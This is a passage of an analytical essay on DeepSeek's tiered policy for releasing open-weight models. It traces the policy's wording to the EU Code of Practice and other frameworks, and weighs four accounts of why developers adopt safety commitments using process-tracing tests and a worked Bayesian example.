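Relative tiers have some practical advantages. Developers have struggled to define absolute thresholds and often use words such as "critical" or "substantial" instead. DeepSeek can already run the same test on two models and compare the results. Relative tiers can also be stricter than absolute thresholds while models are weak. If the best open model scored 25, a model scoring 30 would be L2, but under an absolute threshold of 58 its developer would not have to do anything.

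Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, had already used a relative test. In its framework of February 2025, it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model would not meet that description if another available model could enable the same outcome. Developers in any country that give their weights away have an obvious interest in this reasoning.

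The tiers may require little of DeepSeek at present. V4 Pro trailed the leading open-weight models in Concordia AI's tests, so it would probably have been rated L1 in most areas. If the policy had been in force in August, it would have required tests without filters but might not have delayed the release at all.

### Where the wording came from

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek drew on the Shanghai framework. This is plausible, since Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, was assessing V4 Pro that autumn. But the more detailed Chinese accounts do not mention the framework. 程 writes only that DeepSeek may draw on leading research in the field for its red-line analysis.

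The link with the European Union's Code of Practice is easier to establish, because the two texts share distinctive wording. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. They are the same as DeepSeek's, except that the European list adds radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. The descriptions are close too:

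| Subject | EU Code | DeepSeek's policy, from Chinese press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | People may lose the ability to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model |
| Manipulation | Distorting behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personal targeting | Manipulating behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion and deception |
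| Misuse | Significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors |
| Sources of risk | Capabilities, propensities, and what a model can access and where people deploy it | Capabilities, tendencies, available resources and the deployment setting |
| Accepting a risk | Acceptance criteria with a safety margin | A safety margin below the red line, required for L3 |

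Two companies worried about runaway AI might both write about shutting it down, but they would be much less likely to choose the same three verbs in the same order, with the same adverb. DeepSeek also says it is concerned with risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), and the AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities". The wording makes the Code a very likely source, though not necessarily a direct one, since DeepSeek could have found the language in a Chinese template or a later version of the Shanghai framework.

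The comparison with open models also has a European precedent, with a narrower purpose. Signatories of the Code promise to protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. DeepSeek uses a similar comparison for a more consequential decision, whether to release a model for anyone to download. Its version is stricter in one respect, because a model must be weaker in each risk area to count as L1 throughout.

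Other features suggest sources outside Europe. DeepSeek's policy covers biological and chemical risks but not nuclear ones. The Shanghai laboratory's tests covered the same combination, and OpenAI's framework groups risks in the same way. However, OpenAI's framework cannot have been the only source, because DeepSeek's policy also covers persuasion, which OpenAI stopped treating as a category of severe risk in April 2025. The Shanghai laboratory and the EU both kept that category. The four areas therefore look like the European list without the nuclear part, or like the Shanghai list with deception, self-replication and uncontrolled research merged into loss of control. DeepSeek's drafters may well have consulted both.

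### Which account expects which feature?

The policy's defence of open weights is the feature that localization explains best. 程 reports that DeepSeek credits open release with speeding up research, supporting the economy, letting outsiders inspect models, keeping users' data under local control and reducing dependence on any single system that might fail. These beliefs are older than the policy. In an English document explaining how its models work, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach". The beliefs also match national policy. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) concluded in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models, though they saw no guarantee that the support would continue.

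DeepSeek's practice also changed, at least on paper, as localization requires. DeepSeek is known for giving its models away, but it now accepts that some should stay on its own servers. If it had only wanted to protect its existing practice, it could have published the arguments for openness and left out L3.

Strategic mimicry explains the internal records more easily. DeepSeek's most important decision would be to release the weights of an L3 model. The evidence for it would be what Yicai Global calls "traceable internal written records", while the public would see a summary on the model card. This arrangement would suit a company that wanted credit for caution without being bound by it very well, especially as the policy sets no numerical limits for the red lines.

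Detailed results can help attackers, and both the Seoul text and the EU Code allow developers to withhold some of them from the public. A signatory of the Code must still give its evidence to the AI Office, whereas DeepSeek names no equivalent recipient. Chinese regulators could probably demand the records, and a written trail would then protect the company's managers. That would give DeepSeek a reason to keep accurate records that has little to do with its reputation abroad.

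Copying from uncertainty explains the European vocabulary more simply than inducement does. DeepSeek had very little experience of writing safety documents. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card for V3.2, released a year earlier, did not mention any safety tests before release. The Code offered ready-made definitions that lawyers and scientists had argued over for months. The timing gives inducement some support, since the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on the largest models four months before DeepSeek published its policy. But a developer preparing to satisfy the Commission would need to do more than adopt the Code's vocabulary. The press accounts describe no commitments to European authorities, and ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the AI Act may still have to test DeepSeek's models themselves.

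The stronger inducement may have come from Beijing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) described an emerging official approach with three tiers. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. DeepSeek published its own three tiers four months later. A company whose reputation depends on open weights has good reason to show officials that it can sort its models without being told to. That would count as inducement even without an explicit threat.

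The match is far from exact. Officials seem to want to keep the most sensitive technology in the country, whereas DeepSeek could offer an L3 model to foreign customers through its website. DeepSeek's tiers are also based on the danger of misuse and loss of control, so they would not stop it from exporting a commercially valuable model that scored low on both. If the policy was meant for Beijing, it addresses concerns about safety better than concerns about who gets the technology.

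The committee is the clearest case of a foreign idea attached to a Chinese institution. Western frameworks usually give the decision to executives or a safety board. DeepSeek gives it to a "science and technology ethics committee" with a chair, two vice-chairs and at least seven members. Chinese rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, already require many organisations that do sensitive research to have a committee of that name, with a chair, vice-chairs and at least seven members. Discussing cyberattacks in an ethics committee is less odd than it may seem, because Chinese officials had classed loss of control as an ethical risk in 2024.

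Those rules also require some members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek draws its committee's members from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and 刘 reports that it will invite outside experts when necessary. If this is the committee that the rules require, it should have permanent outside members. If it is a separate body, DeepSeek has kept the usual committee structure but made outside participation optional. Strategic mimicry would predict the lack of permanent outside members, although G42's board also consists entirely of employees. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, but the separation will be less complete on the committee, where product and operations staff help to approve the release.

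The less conspicuous parts of the policy are the best evidence for internalization. DeepSeek plans to test a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and it prefers safeguards that still work after someone has downloaded the weights. These measures are sensible responses to real problems for an open-weight developer, and a casual reader would hardly have thought less of the company for leaving them out. They suggest that somebody at DeepSeek had thought seriously about how its models could cause harm. It is unclear whether that person could stop a release, since the product team has a seat on the committee and DeepSeek has yet to announce a model in L2 or L3.

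## What each account predicts, and which events tell them apart

If DeepSeek ever rates a model L3, its decision about the weights will reveal more about its motives than its policy does. A company would publish such a policy if it believed in safety thresholds, wanted credit for caution, had reworked a foreign idea for Chinese purposes, or needed to satisfy a regulator or chip supplier. All four accounts predict that developers will publish frameworks, so publication doesn't show which one is right. Publishing also takes little effort, since METR offers a sample framework that any developer can adapt.

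Social scientists call accounts observationally equivalent when they predict the same evidence equally well. Suppose that under each of the four accounts a large developer had a 90 per cent chance of publishing a framework by the end of 2026. Someone who gave each account a 25 per cent chance of being right before seeing a framework should still do so afterwards. The same would be true if the chance of publication were 20 per cent under every account.

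Historians of nuclear weapons face a similar problem. The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, perhaps because its leaders feared retaliation or came to regard such weapons as unacceptable. In 1999 the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a "nuclear taboo" was part of the reason. She studied conflicts that fear of retaliation explains poorly, such as the 1991 war against Iraq, and searched documents and memoirs for what officials had said about using the bomb. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, points out that she needed a lot of description to establish that the bombing of Japan had horrified people, how widespread the reaction was, and whether it amounted to a taboo. Researchers who study AI companies can also look for cases where a rival explanation is weak, but they have far fewer internal records.

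### Two tests from process tracing

Process tracing is the close study of evidence about how one thing led to another within a single case. Two of its tests are especially useful here.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an account is true. Failing the test eliminates an account, but passing it doesn't prove the account true. If Washington made its approval of chips for the Gulf conditional on a safety framework, every company that won approval on similar terms should have had one. Humain won approval for as many chips as G42 without a framework, so that claim fails. The test doesn't rule out a looser claim, that G42 hoped a framework would make it look trustworthy, because this doesn't imply that Humain needed one.

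A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that only one account predicts. Finding it strongly supports that account, while failing to find it weakens the account only slightly. The closest example in the AI record is the statement by G42's chief executive that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. An executive acting from conviction would be unlikely to give that reason. But he was talking about suppliers, so the statement does not show why G42 wrote a safety framework. No Chinese or Gulf developer is known to have made a similar admission about its framework. That is only slight evidence against inducement, because companies seldom say that they adopted a principle for money.

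Most of the evidence about AI companies is weaker than this. Collier calls such evidence "straw in the wind" because it shifts the balance a little without confirming or eliminating any account. For example, on 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report warning that the risks of Chinese open-weight models were increasing as the models became more capable. DeepSeek published its policy thirteen days later. 程 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced plans to slow down earlier that week. The timing slightly favours inducement or a concern for status. But DeepSeek had probably started work on the policy before these events, since it needed time to set up a committee and agree on three tiers.

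Defenders of an account that fails a hoop test can often rescue it by revising it. One such revision is that Washington had stopped caring about safety frameworks before Humain existed. TASO, a British research centre for higher education, advises in a briefing on process tracing that the bigger the revision, the more important it is to derive new predictions and test them. Otherwise, a researcher can explain away every awkward fact separately. The revised account predicts that G42 would then have let its framework lapse, but G42 kept the text and published a transparency report. This is fairly strong evidence against the revision, but it doesn't rule it out.

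### What should happen next under each account

The events that best distinguish the accounts remove one reason for keeping a promise and leave the others in place. For instance, if a supplier cuts off a developer's chips, an adopter that complied to get chips loses its reason to comply, while one that believes in the norm does not. The table gives the typical response to seven such events. Because localization concerns the content of a norm, its column assumes that the domestic purpose behind the adapted version still exists.

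| Event | Internalization | Localization | Strategic mimicry | Inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model reaches the frontier in a dangerous domain | Withholds the weights, even at a loss | Restricts the model in ways that serve domestic aims, such as keeping it in China | Reinterprets the test or hides the result, then releases | Withholds the weights only if the provider of the benefit objects to release |
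| Western governments or laboratories drop their commitments | Keeps its rules and may criticise the retreat | Changes little | Drops its rules if its audience was Western | Changes little, unless they provided the benefit |
| EU enforcement weakens | Changes nothing | Changes little | Puts less effort into documents for European readers | Drops rules it followed for access to Europe |
| Washington grants chips or cuts them off | Changes nothing | Changes little | Changes little, unless Washington was the audience | Tightens its rules to win chips and relaxes them after a cut-off |
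| A binding Chinese law arrives | Goes further where the law has gaps | Merges its framework with the law's categories | Does what inspectors can see | Does what penalties and licences require |
| A serious incident happens at home | Admits its own failures and tightens rules on related dangers | Tightens rules on that kind of incident, through existing institutions | Issues statements but changes little | Acts if officials or customers demand it |
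| A domestic rival releases weights that the framework would withhold | Still withholds its own weights and objects | Follows the official line, or asks officials for a common rule | Releases too, and points to the rival | Releases too, unless it would lose the benefit |

Events involving chips and European enforcement can separate inducement from the other accounts, but they help little in choosing between internalization and localization. A domestic incident would help more with that choice, because a developer that has internalized the norm should also worry about dangers the incident did not involve. If a company responded to a bank hack by improving its biological tests, localization would have trouble explaining it. A binding law would make mimicry and inducement harder to tell apart, because under either account a company would do about as much as inspectors could check.

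The rival's release would be a weak test of DeepSeek because DeepSeek's tiers change with its rivals' models, so it could publish the weights without breaking its policy, whatever its motive. The test works better for a developer with fixed thresholds.

An eighth event, a relaxation of pressure from Beijing, might distinguish the accounts better than any of the seven. Chinese officials had become more interested in controlling powerful models by the autumn of 2026, and this alone could explain much of what companies did. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The October proposal for export controls did not settle the matter. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets it as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models,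 not that it was about to. If officials later firmly backed openness and companies kept removing hacking material from their training data, pressure from Beijing could no longer explain the removal.

### Scoring the events so far

Only some of these events have happened, and often in a form that tests the accounts poorly.

The best example of a Chinese model at the frontier in a dangerous domain is the code-breaking M4. MiniMax let only approved Chinese research institutions use some of M4's abilities. This restriction favours localization, because a company worried only about misuse would have had less reason to exclude trustworthy foreign institutions. Inducement explains the restriction almost as well, since pressure from Beijing could have produced the same rule.

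Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a less useful case, although it was the stronger model overall when it appeared in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models. The index is a general ranking, so a high rank does not show that a model is dangerous. Scientific American reports that Moonshot planned to release the weights ten days after unveiling the model, and that demand had already overwhelmed the company's computing capacity. Releasing the weights would let other companies serve customers that Moonshot could not, so Moonshot had a commercial reason to release them whatever it thought about the risks.

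Western laboratories weakened their commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet five Chinese developers took new safety measures between August and December. This counts against mimicry of Western laboratories and modestly favours localization, since the pressure that increased in the meantime was mostly Chinese. However, Western laboratories had partly reversed their retreat by the time DeepSeek published its policy. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's policy is therefore a poor guide to what the company would do if American developers became less cautious.

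In July 2026 the EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. The rules relevant here, the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, stayed in force, so DeepSeek's use of European wording five months later does not support any one account over the others.

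The evidence on chips is mixed. After Washington approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, G42 left its safety framework unchanged and Humain still had none a month later. This counts against inducement, at least as an explanation of safety frameworks. But Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for its framework a month after Washington blacklisted it, which slightly favours inducement or a concern for status. This evidence is weak because Mistral missed the same deadline and had not lost access to anything.

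China has passed no binding law on catastrophic risk, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that it added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Enforcement has focused on other rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and on particular sectors, and Mills mentions penalties for the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling. This supports localization at the level of the state, because officials first enforced the part of AI safety closest to their long-standing concern with content. It is weak evidence about companies, which had to label their content whatever they believed.

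No serious domestic incident is publicly known. The nearest substitute is a series of official warnings about autonomous agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can act on a user's computer. A major standards body followed these with a 90-page report that mapped eleven threats and proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI. This response fits localization because it went through institutions China already had, but most countries would probably have responded similarly. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested by a rival's release.

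### A worked example

Bayes's rule can combine scores like these, which are hard to add up by eye. The researcher multiplies the initial probability of each account by the likelihood of the evidence if that account were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the new probabilities. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, apply the method to qualitative research, where a probability expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, recalls a colleague's remark that the method makes transparent the judgements researchers have to make anyway.

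The example below uses two facts: a developer showed restraint against its own interests without being compelled from abroad, and it disclosed little about its safety tests. The likelihoods are illustrative guesses.

| Account | Initial probability | Likelihood of restraint | Likelihood of scarce disclosure | Product of the likelihoods | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalization | 25% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 15% |
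| Localization | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Strategic mimicry | 25% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 15% |
| Inducement | 25% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 31% |

The equal initial probabilities cancel out, so each account's updated probability is the product of its likelihoods divided by the sum of these products across all the accounts, 0.39. For localization this is 0.15 ÷ 0.39, or about 38 per cent.

If restraint were the only evidence, internalization would be the most probable account at 40 per cent, and mimicry would fall to 7 per cent. Scarce disclosure then makes internalization much less probable, because we would expect a convinced developer to publish its tests. Localization ends up the most probable because neither fact would be very surprising if it were true, even though it does not have the highest likelihood for either one.

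That lead is fragile. The following table changes one likelihood at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Internalization | Localization | Strategic mimicry | Inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 38% | 15% | 31% |
| Restraint under inducement: 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 12% | 29% | 12% | 47% |
| Scarce disclosure under internalization: 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 35% | 29% | 12% | 24% |
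| Restraint under mimicry: 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 12% | 29% | 35% | 24% |

A single change is enough to put any of the other three accounts first, and a reasonable person could argue for each of them.

Moonshot may have acted under foreign compulsion when it showed restraint in October 2026, which is the argument for the higher inducement figure. Lawfare reports that in July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and blacklisting were "on the table". The threat was still open in October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models over the allegations. Moonshot therefore had a reason to look responsible. But removing hacking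 material from its training data did not address the complaint, which was about copying. A company trying to avoid sanctions would more naturally have offered evidence of where its training data came from.

Sincere developers might also fairly commonly disclose little. Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, whom the TASO briefing cites, use the example of feeling for change in a pocket to explain when a failed search is strong evidence. Feeling no coins is strong evidence that the pocket has none, because a hand would have found them. A search of public documents can similarly show that a company published no results, but it would miss any tests the company ran but kept private.

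One could also reasonably assign restraint a higher likelihood under mimicry, because several of the autumn measures, such as Zhipu's two-week delay, required little sacrifice and had powerful audiences.

### When the two facts do not belong together

The calculation multiplies the two likelihoods, which is correct only if, under each account, learning one fact does not change the chance of the other. This is doubtful for mimicry, because a mimic would hold back a model for show and so would publicize it. If its chance of scarce disclosure fell from 0.6 to 0.1 once it had shown restraint, the probability of mimicry would be 3 per cent instead of 15, and that of localization would rise to 44 per cent.

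Counting the same evidence repeatedly is a bigger danger. Five Chinese developers took safety measures in the autumn of 2026, but they faced the same officials and the same news about AI-assisted hacking, so their decisions may not be independent. Leaving disclosure aside, the likelihoods above would put internalization at 70 per cent and mimicry below one in ten thousand if these were five independent acts of restraint. But if all five companies were responding to one signal from Beijing, their measures would provide little more evidence than a single company's.

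The two facts may also describe different companies. Suppose one developer showed restraint but its disclosure record is unknown, while another disclosed little and never faced a decision that called for restraint. Separate calculations would give internalization 40 per cent for the first company and mimicry 43 per cent for the second. Combining their records would produce the 38 per cent for localization, even though the evidence on neither company supports that conclusion.

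Something similar can happen with a single company over time. The disclosure count, for example, ends before most of the autumn's safety measures. A developer might have published nothing in 2023 because it had no safety team, then restrained a model in 2026 because it had hired one. The calculation assumes that its motive stayed the same. A better calculation would cover one company and start again wherever there was evidence that its motive had changed.

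Finally, the probabilities add up to 100 per cent only because the example assumes that exactly one account is true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted Sherry Zaks's criticism that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. If DeepSeek rebuilt European rules for Chinese conditions because it expected Beijing to reward it, localization and inducement would both be right. One solution is to split localization into "rebuilt out of conviction" and "rebuilt to please officials" and give each its own likelihoods. This makes the question more precise but requires more guesses.

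### Does the motive matter?

One might object that a developer's motives don't matter if its behaviour is the same. A model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen is equally safe whether its developer acted from conscience or from fear of a regulator. Inspectors can check test records but can't observe motives, and a company with thousands of employees may not have a single motive. Requiring sincerity would also remove the main advantage of if-then commitments, which is that people can accept them without agreeing about the danger.

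The usual reply is that motives decide what happens when a promise becomes more burdensome to keep. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical laboratories with the same framework, both value their audience's approval (*a*) at 5, but Alder gives the norm itself a weight (*v*) of 4 and Birch gives it none. Both keep the promise when the burden is 3, only Alder keeps it at 7, and neither does at 10.

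The objection therefore holds for promises that cost very little to keep and for those that cost an extreme amount. But frontier developers are likely to face costs in between, because the models that most need restraint are often the ones that would earn the most. A lapse can also be permanent, because a developer that releases dangerous weights cannot get them back.

Motive also affects which policies will work. If G42 keeps its framework to stay on good terms with American suppliers, cutting off its chip supply would remove its reason to keep the framework. A cut-off would have little effect on the safety practices of a developer that believed in them, though it might make cooperation harder. Publicity would do more to restrain a developer that wanted status than one that cared only about its export licence.

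One could still argue that motive is irrelevant because good policy should work whether governments are sincere or cynical. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China could make its appeals for international cooperation more credible by passing binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Foreign governments could then rely on the rules without having to decide why Beijing had passed them.

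How much such a law raises *a* depends on the penalty and on enforcement. Mills puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million, which is small compared with the income from a successful frontier model. Such a law would also shift the question of motive from the company to the state. Officials who passed a law to gain credibility abroad might hesitate to enforce it against a national champion that was falling behind its American rivals.

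A foreign government could estimate how likely a promise is to survive the loss of foreign rewards and attention without first identifying a single motive. Internalization and localization both predict that it would survive, provided that the domestic reasons remain. Their combined probability is 54 per cent in the original example and between 41 and 65 per cent in the three variations. This range is wide, but the combined probability is more stable than the ranking of the accounts. Even at 65 per cent, there is about a one-in-three chance that the promise would lapse. Because a release of weights is irreversible, a cautious government would want some means of inspection whichever account it found most convincing.
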